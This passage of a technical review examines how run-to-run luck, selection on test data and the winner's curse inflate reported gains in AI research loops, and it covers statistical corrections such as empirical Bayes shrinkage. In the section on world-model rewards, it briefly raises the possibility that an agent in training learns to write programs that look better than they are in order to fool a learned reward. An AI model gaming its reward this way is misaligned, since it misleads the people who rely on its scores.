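In the simplest version, the untrained model answered 200 mathematics problems twice, choosing the most likely next word at every step, which should give the same answers both times. But it got 6 problems right only on the second run and 9 right only on the first. Most of these changes came from the way a server handles many requests together. In a direct test, the number of problems whose result changed fell from 16 to 4 when the requests were sent one at a time.

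A common way to show that training has taught a model something new is to count the problems it never solved before training but solves at least once afterward. An untrained model given 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems missed 25 of them, then solved 7 of those 25 (28 percent) when the evaluation was repeated. Across all pairs of evaluations of the untrained model, this figure ranged from 0 to 36 percent. Models trained on their own answers scored between 17 and 36 percent, so this measure could not distinguish them from the untrained model. A model trained on answers from a stronger model scored 55 to 67 percent, well above that range.

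Each of the seven false discoveries rested on a single correct answer, so requiring two would have removed them all from this pair of evaluations. But across 110 pairs with that requirement, the untrained model still appeared to have learned 5.8 percent of the problems it had missed. An estimate of the noise is itself noisy, so a rule chosen because it removes the noise in one comparison will look better than it is.

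The study's final method pooled eleven evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and tested each problem separately against it. It found no false improvements when applied to the untrained model. Training on the stronger model's answers improved performance on 33 to 37 of the 60 problems, depending on the seed. Training on the model's own most common answers improved performance on 19 problems with one seed and 4 with each of the other two. Training on its own answers changed average accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points across the three seeds. The direction of the effect had also varied between seeds on the easier problems described earlier.

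One version of the study used reinforcement learning with the model's most common answer as the reward signal, and it failed in a way that was invisible from inside the training loop. Between two updates with one seed, the accuracy of that answer on the training problems rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent, while the share of test answers that ran on until they hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent. With all three seeds, the model eventually collapsed into endless repetition. These results come from short training runs on one 8-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that longer self-training would fail too.

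### Choosing a model on the test set

AutoML software tries many models and settings on a table of data and keeps the best. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited their own AutoML program, Orcetra, which had apparently beaten two established programs. It had the best score on 57.1 percent of 513 datasets, with a limit of 60 seconds per dataset. But Orcetra scored every candidate on the test data and reported the highest result, while the other two programs selected their models using training data and used the test data once. Orcetra also exceeded the time limit, taking a median of 120 seconds.

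Zhang and Zhao fixed both problems and repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4 to 34.3 percent, and Orcetra no longer differed significantly from either rival. To isolate the effect of choosing models on the test data, they recorded during each search both the best test score and the test score of the model that did best on separate validation data. On the 104 datasets where they could compare the two, choosing on the test data raised the win rate by 4.8 percentage points. They attribute most of the remaining fall to computing time.

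That attribution rests partly on ruling out other explanations, and an earlier experiment does not fit it well. In a 30-second contest against one rival, the two programs used almost the same median time, yet Orcetra still won on 78.4 percent of datasets. Choosing on the test data may have mattered more in that contest than in the repeat.

The audit also tested a quick way to estimate the inflation. If K equally good candidates have independent errors, the best score exceeds the true accuracy on average by at most

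σ√(2 ln K), where σ = √(p(1 − p)/m)

Here p is the accuracy and m is the number of test items. With about 40 candidates and a typical test set of 6,000 rows, σ is 0.56 points and the square root is 2.72. Calculated separately for each dataset, the formula gives an inflation of about 1.30 points, while the measured inflation was 0.27 points.

Zhang and Zhao stress that the formula gives an upper limit, not a prediction. Its main weakness is that it includes noise the candidates share because they are tested on the same rows. The square root is also somewhat larger than the exact value of κ, which is 2.16 for 40 candidates. Some of the difference arises because the measured figure compares the best test score with that of an already well-chosen model, not with that of the average candidate.

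The inflation averaged 0.27 points but was unevenly spread. It was exactly zero on two-thirds of the classification datasets, because selecting on validation data gave a model with the same test score, but it reached 3.25 points on one dataset. Orcetra's median lead over its better rival in the original comparison was only 0.10 points, so even a small bias could determine the winner in many cases.

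### Real gains behind an inflated score

The size of the inflation does not show whether a loop is working. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs with 16 items, the final score was about 17 points too high on TREC, where true accuracy rose by 14 points. It was 13 points too high on Banking77 and 20 on GSM8K, where true accuracy barely moved.

In one of Shawn's experiments, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and deleting it was known to greatly improve the model's mathematics. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the loop adopted 3.4 changes per run, and 42 percent of them brought no improvement on the separate problems. It still found the important change and finished with accuracy 57 points higher, the same gain as under a much stricter rule that adopted only that change. But anyone who learned from the loop's record of successes would have picked up several false lessons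 along with the true one.

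## Studies of models that learn from research outcomes

Besides the logs of improvement loops, researchers have had models learn from conference papers, public leaderboards, agents' search histories, full experiment logs and rewards from live experiments. Luck affects the results in each source at a different point, and some sources contain results that people or agents have already selected.

### Pairs from papers and leaderboards

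Wen and colleagues trained their predictor on 6,000 pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested it on 1,585 more. Every test pair included at least one method published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. With this training and a tool that looked up earlier papers, the model picked the recorded winner in 77 percent of the test pairs, compared with 51.9 percent with the tool alone. On the 45 pairs that specialists judged, the trained system scored 64.4 percent and the specialists' majority vote scored 48.9 percent.

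Most of the work on label quality aimed to make the labels match the papers. A language model extracted the results and sometimes recorded a measure as higher-is-better when lower was better. Student annotators corrected the test pairs against the papers, and the share of mistakes found in spot checks fell from 11 to 2.5 percent over four rounds. The training pairs had no such check. The annotators also could not tell whether a method had won by luck, because they compared each label with the paper, not with a new experiment.

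Each label comes from a vote over at least three benchmarks, which removes some of the luck. If a single benchmark gives the wrong winner 24 percent of the time and the errors are independent, a vote of three benchmarks is wrong about 15 percent of the time. But when the same trained model is tested on all three, a lucky seed can raise all three scores, so the vote probably helps less than that.

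Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, took their outcomes from leaderboards, public tables that rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 leaderboards and set 869 pairs aside for testing. An answer counted as correct only if the model gave it when shown the two ideas in both orders, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the labels raised its accuracy from 20.1 to 77.1 percent, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without this training.

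Leaderboard entries usually come from different papers, so they may differ in how the data was prepared or how carefully the methods were tuned. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing methods only within a paper. Mule and colleagues instead left out pairs with close results, meaning those less than 0.8 standard deviations apart, where the standard deviation is that of all the scores on the leaderboard. They sorted the remaining pairs into groups with gaps of about one, two and three standard deviations.

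Leaving out close pairs should remove many wrong labels, but the unit here is the spread of the entries, not the noise in a repeated run. If a leaderboard's methods are nearly equal, most of that spread may be noise. Under the normal model, the chance that a label names the better idea depends on both the gap and the reliability of the scores:

| Gap (standard deviations of the leaderboard) | Label correct, reliability 0.2 | Label correct, reliability 0.8 |
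|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 92% |
| 2 | 76% | 99.8% |
| 3 | 86% | over 99.9% |

The trained model was right on 71 percent of the pairs with the smallest gaps, 86 percent of the middle group and 85 percent of the pairs with the largest gaps. Wrong labels could explain part of the difference, but large gaps are also easier to predict, and only repeated runs could separate the two explanations. Mule and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain noise from the leaderboards.

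Luck can also put false explanations into the training data. To teach a model to reason about ideas, Mule and colleagues asked GPT-5 to compare 2,125 pairs of ideas and kept the 1,369 answers in which it chose the recorded winner. This removes bad arguments when the record is right, but when the worse idea won by luck, it keeps an argument for that idea and discards any argument for the better one. Training on these explanations hardly improved accuracy until reinforcement learning followed, so the study can't show how much harm the false explanations did.

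### Records that selection has already shaped

Published papers often compare a new method that its inventors worked hard to improve with a baseline they put less work into. Suppose a team tries five variants of a new method, all exactly as good as the baseline, and runs each variant and the baseline once. The best variant will beat the baseline five times in six, and if the team writes a paper only when it does, every paper will report an improvement.

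A predictor trained on such papers could learn that new methods beat old ones. This rule would work well on other papers but badly on ideas that nobody has screened. Wen and colleagues checked whether their system relied on it by splitting their test pairs according to whether the newer idea had won, and accuracy was similar either way. But in Mule and colleagues' tests, most of the trained models favored newer ideas when the score gap was large.

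A better test uses ideas that have not passed through publication. Wen and colleagues obtained 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models, half of them written by an AI. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea for another study. Excluding ties, the predictor got 21 of 33 comparisons between an idea and its baseline right, or 63.6 percent. With so few pairs, its true accuracy on ideas like these could plausibly be from 47 to 78 percent. Selection in the published record would cause a drop like this one from 77 percent, but the sample is too small to establish the drop, and the ideas also covered a narrower field.

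Selection affects the human comparison too. Wen and colleagues report that the best expert on each topic, identified from the same test answers, was right 60 percent of the time, and they present this as a ceiling on human performance. Each topic had five experts and about nine pairs. If five people guess independently on nine pairs, the best will average 69 percent. The experts' answers were not independent, which lowers that figure, but 60 percent is still no evidence that the best experts had any skill at this task.

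The same problem arises with reports of what AI agents have achieved. Wen and colleagues report that a paper written entirely by an AI passed peer review at a conference workshop. The people running the system started with 256 candidate papers and chose three by hand, and the reviewers accepted one. A model trained only on the accepted paper would learn nothing from the other 255.

### A label that favours ideas with more attempts

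An agent's complete search history avoids some of this selection, but the way researchers label it can bring the selection back. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) uses histories from AIRA-dojo, an agent that writes programs for machine learning tasks. The agent repeatedly takes the program with the highest validation score so far and writes a modified version of it. The programs form a tree, in which two modifications of the same program are siblings. The researchers extracted 1,000 pairs of siblings and asked language models which sibling in each pair would lead to the better result.

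They dropped pairs whose normalised test scores differed by less than 0.01, so that small differences between runs would not decide the label. They used the same cut-off for every task, but some tasks are presumably noisier than others, so a gap of 0.01 that is solid evidence on one task may be worthless on a noisier one.

The label itself is a larger problem. The winning sibling is the one whose branch, meaning the sibling and all its descendants, contains the highest test score. Foster and colleagues chose this label because a program that scores badly at first may be easy to fix and extend, and a good judge of research should see that. But the label uses the best of many scores, so it favors larger branches. Suppose one sibling has a branch of ten programs and the other has a branch of two. If all twelve programs are equally good on average, the larger branch contains the highest score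 ten times in twelve.

Branch size also depends on luck, because the agent keeps returning to whichever program has the best validation score. One lucky score can lead to more descendants for a program, which make it more likely to be labeled the better one. Dropping near-ties doesn't prevent this, since extra attempts can produce a large gap. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that programs with stronger early scores get more chances to reach a high score, but don't discuss how much of that early strength might be luck. Comparing the expected best of an equal number of descendants from each branch would remove the advantage of size.

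The language models' weights stay fixed in this study, so the pairs test their judgment and do not train it. Foster and colleagues did use a similar set of 990 pairs, which included near-ties, to improve the prompt. The chosen prompt scored 59.0 percent and the original scored 57.7 percent, a difference smaller than the sampling error of either figure. The same model with the improved prompt scored 64.7 percent on the main set, which had no near-ties, but it also had the maximum reasoning effort and as much of the search history as would fit.

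The best single model reached 67.4 percent accuracy by reading code and past scores. Letting a model run small pilot experiments raised accuracy to 78.5 percent with a time limit of five minutes and 84.0 percent with a limit of four hours.

Foster and colleagues base their main claims on a test that does not use these labels. At each step, AIRA-dojo wrote 15 possible modifications and the preference model chose one to run. Over 20 tasks with ten seeds each, the average score was 0.684 when the choice was random, 0.711 when the model only read the candidates and 0.729 when it could run pilots. A score of one matches the best published result. The agent never sees the test scores, so it cannot select for luck in them. The improvement is barely statistically significant. A guided run beats an unguided one on a random task about 59 percent of the time, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals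 are just above 50. The paper also reports new records on two tasks, but each seems to come from a single run out of ten, so these scores probably include more luck than the averages do.

### A log that keeps the failures

Wang and colleagues assembled records that are better for training a model. They kept 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, including failed runs and changes that made the score worse. The experiments took 171,862 GPU-hours, and each record comes from a single run.

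They asked the language model to forecast a change's median gain, the value that half of all repeated runs would exceed. Each record shows the gain from only one run, so the model has to infer the typical result from gains that are all affected by luck. It can do this because it sees failures as well as successes. One drawback of using the median to guide action is that, like pairwise labels, it ignores rare disasters.

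Adding records from the same setting to the prompt improved the forecasts substantially, raising their average rank correlation with the measured results from 0.506 to 0.774 across five settings. Rank correlation is one when the predicted and measured orders agree perfectly and zero when they are unrelated. In one setting, which involved training a language model with 100 million parameters, raising the forecaster's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest level without records increased the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648. With records and the lowest effort, it was 0.892.

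Correlations this high also limit how noisy the measured gains can be. A forecaster cannot predict the luck in a future run, so its correlation with measured gains can't exceed the square root of their reliability. In the 100-million-parameter setting, a correlation of about 0.9 implies a reliability of at least 0.8. Differences between single runs there must be mostly real, at least across the full range of changes. Reliability could be much lower among the best few changes, because their gains are closer together.

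Wang and colleagues repeated some runs, but only of the unmodified baselines. For the five settings that train ordinary language models from scratch, they ran each baseline with three seeds and found standard deviations of 0.0034 to 0.0057 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They caution that these figures do not show how noisy the results of any particular change are.

Retraining and testing the baseline 21 times, in a setting where a small model learned mathematics from its own answers, gave a standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points. If the results of the changes are equally noisy and the baseline's average is accurate, even a perfect forecaster would miss by about 0.47 points on average. Records cut the forecasting model's average error from 1.58 to 0.91 points, so around half of the remaining error may be luck. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the same kind of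 noise floor directly in *TasteVal*.

The tests of choosing three candidates from sixteen are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues defined regret as the best measured gain in the group minus the best measured gain among the three picks. In the 100-million-parameter setting, records reduced regret from 0.0028 to 0.0007 bits per byte, but both figures are below the baseline's seed noise of 0.0054. They averaged regret over 200 random groupings, but every grouping reshuffles the same 160 recorded gains, so a candidate with a lucky run repeatedly looks like the best of its group. Since no forecaster could predict that luck, the very low regret suggests that the top candidate in most groups was well ahead of the others.

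In a longer simulation, a forecaster chose three experiments in each of eight rounds and then saw their recorded results. The final "best gain" was the highest of the 24 measured gains, and the winning experiment was not rerun. Starting with records from the same setting raised the best gain by 15.8 percent over starting with none, and starting with records from other settings raised it by 11.6 percent. If all 24 changes were equally good and each measurement had noise of 0.0054, the best one would look about 0.011 better than it was.

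Every method in the simulation benefits from this inflation, so the comparison between methods is more trustworthy than the gains themselves, though the methods may not benefit equally. A method that finds many good candidates of similar merit has more chances of a lucky top score than one whose picks include a single outstanding candidate. The five simulations are also not independent, because each draws 128 candidates from the same pool of 231. A candidate with a lucky recorded run therefore appears in more than half of them on average.

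### A higher average without a better best idea

Si and colleagues went further and changed the model's weights through reinforcement learning, using the results of real experiments as the reward. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds of training in the mathematics setting, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds in the setting that trained a language model from scratch. The best reward in each round, however, fluctuated with no clear upward trend.

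They attribute this to the model settling on a few simple ideas that reliably ran. In the second setting, 51 of the 128 proposals in the first round involved replacing one standard normalisation method with another or averaging the weights saved at different points in training. In the last round, 119 of 128 did. The model also came to write less reasoning before each proposal. Proposals with longer reasoning had failed more often, probably because they were more complicated.

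The reward scale makes this explanation convincing. The baseline recipe receives a reward of about 0.307, the best recipe from the team's separate evolutionary search would receive 0.318, and a proposal that crashes receives zero. Getting a proposal to run at the baseline level therefore adds nearly thirty times as much reward as improving it from the baseline to the best known recipe. If every working proposal matched the baseline, raising the share that ran from 63 to 80 percent would be enough to raise the average reward from 0.194 to 0.246. The same calculation for mathematics gives an increase from 53 to 71 percent.

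These results could arise without noise, and Si and colleagues provide no evidence that noise caused them. The training algorithm optimises for a high average reward, which safe ideas provide. As proposals become more alike, their scores vary less, so the highest score can stay flat while the average rises. Si and colleagues tried showing the model earlier results, rewarding longer answers and penalising repetition, but none of these changes gave a clear improvement in the early rounds.

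Luck could still have affected what the model learned. Si and colleagues list failed code as a source of noise in the reward. They would have to repeat the training from the same starting point, or run each early proposal several times, to find out whether luck also determined which simple ideas the model converged on.

The evolutionary search produced larger gains, but its results are the best of hundreds. Its top mathematics recipe reached 69.4 percent accuracy, compared with 48.0 for the baseline and 68.8 for the best entry by students on a university course. The 21-point lead over the baseline is too large to be mostly luck, but the 0.6-point lead over the students could easily be. For the other setting, the team reran the winning recipe on the hardware used for a public speed contest, and it reached the target loss in 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline. This result is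 stronger evidence because the rerun played no part in choosing the recipe.

### Predicted rewards with occasional real runs

Yang and colleagues avoided most of the cost of real experiments by training research agents on predicted scores. Their method, World Model RL, asks a language model to read an agent's program for a data science competition and predict its score without running it. They call this predictor a world model. It starts from the same language model as the agent and stays unchanged while the agent learns. They split its error into bias, which repeats whenever the world model scores the same program, and noise, which averages out:

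predicted score = executed score + bias + noise

To measure these errors, the system also runs every program in about 10 percent of the groups, which Yang and colleagues call anchor groups. Each program in these groups has both a predicted score and a real one. The system fits a curve to all the pairs collected so far, mapping predicted scores to real ones and never sloping downward. It then uses the curve to correct every predicted score before computing rewards. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 have averaged 0.6 when run, the corrected score is about 0.6. The system refits the curve during training because the agent's programs change.

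This correction reduces the bias. To limit the effect of noise, the system gives anchor groups more weight in each update. Their weight, relative to one for the other groups, is

1 + (current mean squared error) / (mean squared error at the end of a warm-up period)

where the error is the gap between corrected and real scores. When the warm-up ends, this weight is two, so the 10 percent of groups with real runs supply about 18 percent of the total weight. If the predictions get worse, that share rises, but slowly. For anchor groups to carry half the weight, the squared error would have to grow eightfold.

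The table shows average percentile ranks on competition leaderboards for two sizes of agent. None of the test competitions appeared in training.

| Agent and training reward | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, real runs only | 883 | 15.2 | 25.7 |
| 4B, predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 23.1 |
| 4B, World Model RL | 286 | 16.4 | 28.8 |
| 9B, real runs only | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
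| 9B, predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| 9B, World Model RL | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

World Model RL used less than a third of the computing time of training on real runs and scored higher in all four comparisons. Mixing real and predicted rewards without correcting the bias or reweighting scored lower than training on real runs alone. Correcting the bias added 2.2 to 2.8 points to the mixture's score, and reweighting alone added 0.9 to 1.7. Each score averages eight attempts by the trained agent, which reduces the effect of luck in testing but not in training, so the smaller differences could change if someone repeated the training.

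The theory behind the method assumes that the world model's bias preserves order, so that a better program always gets a higher prediction apart from noise. An agent in training may break this assumption by learning to write programs that look better than they are. If that happens, a curve that never slopes downward can bring the programs' scores closer together but can't correct their order.

Yang and colleagues also treat the score from a real run as the truth, which hides the luck that causes the winner's curse. Suppose a program's score varies a lot between seeds and the world model correctly predicts its average. A single run will often differ from that prediction, and the system will count the difference as the world model's error. If many programs are like this, the anchor groups get more weight even though their scores are the less accurate guide to merit. Yang and colleagues describe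 the shift toward real runs on unpredictable tasks as a safe fallback. It is fairly safe in that the agent keeps writing new programs, so luck in their scores tends to cancel over many updates, but it makes learning noisier. The predictions may have helped because they leave out the luck of individual runs, which could partly explain why World Model RL did better than training on real runs alone, though the study did not test this.

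### The missing comparison

None of these six studies compares a model trained on single-run results with the same model trained on averages of repeated runs, so they do not test whether luck in experimental results damages the research judgment a model learns from them. Wang and colleagues showed that single-run records can greatly improve forecasts, but they did not show how much better the forecasts would be with cleaner records.

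In the experiment, one copy of the learner would get a single result for each change, another would get the average of four, and both would forecast averaged results for changes they had not seen. A third copy could get averaged results for a quarter as many changes, which would show whether a fixed budget is better spent on repeats or on testing more changes. The experiment would not be especially expensive. The 480 records in Wang and colleagues' 100-million-parameter setting took 8,572 GPU-hours, so running each one three more times would take about 25,700 more, or roughly $77,000 at their assumed $3 per GPU-hour.

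The effect of repeating runs should depend on which results the learner sees. When reliability is 0.8, a learner that sees every result would probably benefit little from repeats, because luck already averages out across similar changes. A learner that sees only the winner of each batch should benefit more. If the average effect of the changes is zero, luck accounts for about a fifth of each winner's measured gain with single runs, but 6 percent when each result is the average of four runs. The difference should be larger in noisier settings, so a result at 0.8 reliability alone would not settle whether repeats help.

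## Shrinking measured gains toward what is usual

Repeating every experiment would give a learner cleaner records but take several times the resources. Shrinking each measured gain x to μ + h²(x − μ), where μ is the average gain and h² is the reliability, is a correction that takes far fewer resources. Statisticians call the assumed distribution of true effects the prior, and the expected true effect given the data the posterior mean. Estimating the prior from the experimental results themselves is called empirical Bayes.

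### Five candidates worked by hand

A developer first estimates the noise by running the same candidate several times. The variance between its scores estimates the noise variance of one run, and averaging n runs divides that variance by n.

A lab can estimate the noise from the choice of test items without repeat runs by using item-level scores. Suppose two candidates are about equally accurate, but exactly one of them is correct on 20 percent of the items. The difference between them has a variance of about 0.2 per item, and each candidate accounts for half of it. With 100 items, the noise in one candidate's accuracy is √(0.1/100), or 3.2 percentage points. Hu and Tang estimate noise this way. The method misses variation from the training seed, so a lab that trains models also needs some repeat runs.

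Suppose one run has a noise variance of 4, and the lab has run the baseline so often that its average is almost exact. The lab tests five candidates. It runs candidate B four times, which gives B's average a noise variance of 1, and runs the others once each. The measured gains are 4.0, 3.5, 0.5, −0.6 and −2.4 points.

Their mean is 1.0 and their variance is 7.4. The average noise variance is (4 + 1 + 4 + 4 + 4)/5, or 3.4. Subtracting it leaves an estimated true variance of 4.0. Reliability is therefore 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 for a candidate with one run and 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for B.

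| Candidate | Runs | Measured gain | Calculation | Shrunken gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4.0 | 1 + 0.5 × 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 4 | 3.5 | 1 + 0.8 × 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | −0.6 | 1 − 0.5 × 1.6 | 0.2 |
| E | 1 | −2.4 | 1 − 0.5 × 3.4 | −0.7 |

Shrinkage turns A's half-point lead over B into a half-point deficit, because more of A's measured gain than B's is likely to be luck.

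Five candidates are too few to estimate the prior well. With only five, a measured variance of 7.4 is compatible with a true variance anywhere from zero to more than 50. If the measured gains vary less than the noise, the subtraction gives a negative number, which the developer sets to zero, and every candidate's estimate then becomes the average gain. A lab would do better to pool many past experiments of the same type. Shrinkage also suits large experiments that compare many versions at once, which Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019) study in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*.

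### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If all the candidates are equally noisy and share the same prior, the formula is a straight line with a positive slope, so the candidate with the highest measured gain also has the highest shrunken gain. Shrinkage then corrects the estimate of that candidate's gain without changing which candidate is chosen.

The order of the candidates can change if their noise differs, as with A and B. A developer who applied one pooled noise estimate to all five would leave A on top. Separate noise estimates also reduce the advantage that volatile ideas have when a lab keeps only high scores.

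Different priors can change the order too. Suppose changes to the learning rate have averaged a gain of 2 points in the past, while changes to the architecture have averaged a loss of 1, and reliability is 0.5 for both. A learning-rate change that measures 3.0 shrinks to 2.5, and an architecture change that measures 3.5 shrinks to 1.25. The lab has to define these groups before it sees the results, or it could pick whichever grouping gives a favourite idea the highest estimate.

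Errors that a whole batch shares need separate treatment. Hu and Tang derive a version of the formula that splits a candidate's gain into its lead over the batch average, m̄, and the batch's own distance from the usual average:

μ + [s²/(s² + a)] × (x − m̄) + [s²/(s² + a + Kc)] × (m̄ − μ)

Here a is the noise variance specific to each candidate, c is the noise variance they share, and K is the number of candidates. Suppose there are sixteen candidates, with s² = 1, a = 2, c = 2 and μ = 0. If the winner measures 5 points and the batch averages 2, the winner's lead shrinks from 3 points to 1.0, and the batch average shrinks from 2 points to less than 0.06. When sixteen ideas all look good, a weak baseline run is a more likely explanation than sixteen good ideas, at least if the average quality of proposals stays the same between batches.

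### Why the winner needs no further correction

If the prior is right, a winner's shrunken score needs no further reduction to account for its being chosen as the highest. Suppose that all the candidates in a lab's history that measured 4.0 points in a single run have true effects averaging 2.5. Some of them won their batches and others lost, depending on their rivals' scores. Once the prior and the noise are known, those scores carry no information about a candidate's own true effect, so the winners in this group also average 2.5.

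*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) gives the general argument that learning which option won does not change a posterior that already uses all the data, because the data determine the winner. In the lecture notes *Selective Inference*, García Rasines describes this immunity to selection as the traditional Bayesian position but warns that the matter is not so clear-cut.

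How well shrinkage protects against the winner's curse depends on the prior. In the earlier sixteen-candidate example, the winner measures 3.96 points on average and is truly worth 0.79. A developer who thinks the true effects have a standard deviation of two points instead of one will use a reliability of 0.5 and estimate 1.98 points, leaving much of the overestimate in place. A developer who assumes a standard deviation of half a point will estimate 0.23, which is too low.

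Even with the right prior, the estimates are correct only on average over candidates like those in the prior. If the average effect is zero and reliability is 0.2, an idea truly worth 5 points gets an average estimate of 1. Andrews and colleagues make the same objection, that a Bayesian estimate is too high on average for some true effects and too low for others.

They also tested the method on estimates of how well poor children from different American neighbourhoods do as adults. A normal prior reduced the winner's curse but did not remove it. In simulations of the 50 largest metropolitan areas, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 1 percent of the time in one area but over 80 percent of the time in another. The intervals were less reliable, on average, where the normal curve fitted worse.

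### Rare large gains

The example of one idea in a hundred showed that a normal prior undervalues real breakthroughs when they are rare. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine to calculate how large the error could be. Its fitted prior has very heavy tails. A typical test with 20 million users has a standard error of 0.0224 percent.

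They calculate how large a measured gain must be to cover various costs of adopting a change, which gives the change's expected true effect. The last column uses a normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data.

| Measured gain (percent) | Expected effect, heavy-tailed prior | Expected effect, normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.031 |

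The normal prior makes the estimate of the smaller gain twice as large as it should be and cuts the larger gain by more than a third. The smaller gain is conventionally significant, at 2.39 standard errors above zero, but shrinkage still removes four-fifths of it.

One way to avoid assuming a bell curve is Tweedie's formula, whose merits and limits Bradley Efron examines in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If all the experiments have noise variance e², and m(x) is the density of measured gains at x, then

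expected true effect = x + e² × (slope of log m at x)

Where the density falls steeply, there are many more candidates just below x than just above it, so a score of x is more likely to come from a weaker candidate that got lucky. In a long flat tail, the slope is close to zero and the score hardly shrinks. If m is a normal curve, the formula reduces to μ + h²(x − μ). The developer needs only the measured gains, but many of them, because the slope is hardest to estimate in the tail, where the most interesting candidates are.

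Researchers can also learn the correction from data. *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting* (Coey and Cunningham, 2019) randomly splits each experiment into two parts and trains a model to predict the result in the second part from the result in the first. Luck in the first part doesn't help predict the second, so the model learns how much to shrink. On 226 tests of Facebook's News Feed, the mean squared prediction error was 44 percent lower than without shrinkage and 18 percent lower than with the James–Stein estimator, a standard method that shrinks every estimate by a common rule. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) also explores supervised learning as a way to correct selected results.

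Heavy tails also affect how a lab should spend its budget. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a few large, precise experiments are best when the tails are not too heavy. When the tails are very heavy, it is better to try many ideas in smaller experiments, which can still detect a very large gain. But this evidence comes from web products, and AI research may differ. In Hu and Tang's loops the extreme effects were mostly catastrophic rewrites, so a lab would have to check its own records before assuming that its best scores are breakthroughs.

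### Correcting a winner without a prior

Andrews and colleagues correct the winner's estimate without assuming any distribution of true effects. An option wins only if its score exceeds the runner-up's, so when it wins, its score follows a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true effect that would make the observed score the median of that truncated curve. Over repeated use, this estimate is too high as often as it is too low.

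Suppose the winner measures 5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. The correction then depends on the runner-up:

| Runner-up's measured gain | Winner's corrected gain |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.9 |
| 3.0 | 4.4 |
| 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.5 | −0.1 |

A clear winner keeps almost all of its gain. After a near-tie, the estimate falls sharply and becomes very uncertain, because a score just above the cut-off is compatible with a wide range of low true effects. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid method, which first rules out implausible values using a very wide interval that holds for all the options at once. The hybrid's intervals are no longer guaranteed to be reliable for each particular winner, but they remain reliable on average across the options that could win.

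They applied both methods to JOBSTART, a training and job placement programme for American high school dropouts. Between 1985 and 1988, thirteen sites assigned participants at random to the programme or to a control group. The measured effect on earnings was small at twelve sites. At the thirteenth, the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, participants earned over $6,500 more than the control group in total over the third and fourth years. The Department of Labor then sponsored a trial of the San Jose model at twelve other sites, where participants earned $1,135 less than their control groups, with a standard error of $1,315.

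This looks like a winner's curse, and simulations by Andrews and colleagues suggest that one was likely. When they assigned plausible true effects to the thirteen sites, the winning site's estimate was too high nearly 90 percent of the time, typically by almost $2,000. Yet correcting the actual San Jose estimate changed it by at most $3, because San Jose was far ahead of the other sites. The corrected forecasts for the new trial were also entirely positive, so they excluded the loss that the trial found.

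Luck in choosing San Jose therefore can't explain the failure on its own. The original report gave no standard errors for individual sites, so Andrews and colleagues inferred them. The conclusion would change only if the errors were at least 1.72 times as large as they inferred, which would contradict the significance level in that report. They think the new sites probably lacked something that San Jose had, such as its close links with local employers. The four sites that followed the model most faithfully did no better than the rest. An AI lab could also be wrong to blame luck when a change that seemed to help a small model fails on a larger one, because the change may really have worked on the small one.

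The choice of method matters more when there are many close competitors. In the neighbourhood data, the uncorrected estimate was that children in the selected areas would end up 12.25 percentiles higher in the income distribution than children in the average area where families with housing vouchers lived. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, and the estimate conditional on the winners was 8.19. The average interval was 1.13 percentiles wide without correction, 3.58 with the hybrid and 21.46 with the conditional method. The selected areas still look better after correction, but the uncorrected interval badly understates the uncertainty.

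### When a correction changes a decision

If a developer only wants the best of several equally noisy candidates, it is hard to do better than choosing the highest uncorrected score. In simulated experiments, Berman and colleagues compared this with several corrections and found that it gave the lowest regret, the shortfall from the best option, whenever the options differed. Correcting the estimate after choosing with all the data leaves regret unchanged, but reserving data for the estimate increases it because the choice then rests on fewer results. For two ideas that differ by one point, with four runs each and two points of noise per run, the expected regret is 0.24 points, rising to 0.31 if the choice uses only two runs of each. In Andrews and colleagues' JOBSTART simulations, choosing a site with half the data lowered the average benefit at the chosen site by $514, or about a quarter.

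These comparisons gave every option about the same amount of noise, so they don't apply to a choice like the one between A and B.

A correction is more likely to change the decision when the winner has to be good enough to justify replacing something that already works. If a new data filter has a measured gain of 2 points, but adopting it takes enough work that only a gain of at least 1 point would justify the switch, the lab needs to know whether the true gain is nearer 1.6 or 0.4. Berman and colleagues point out that reducing bias can make the estimate more variable, perhaps too variable to tell whether the switch is worthwhile. They recommend leaving the winner's estimate uncorrected when the options are far apart.

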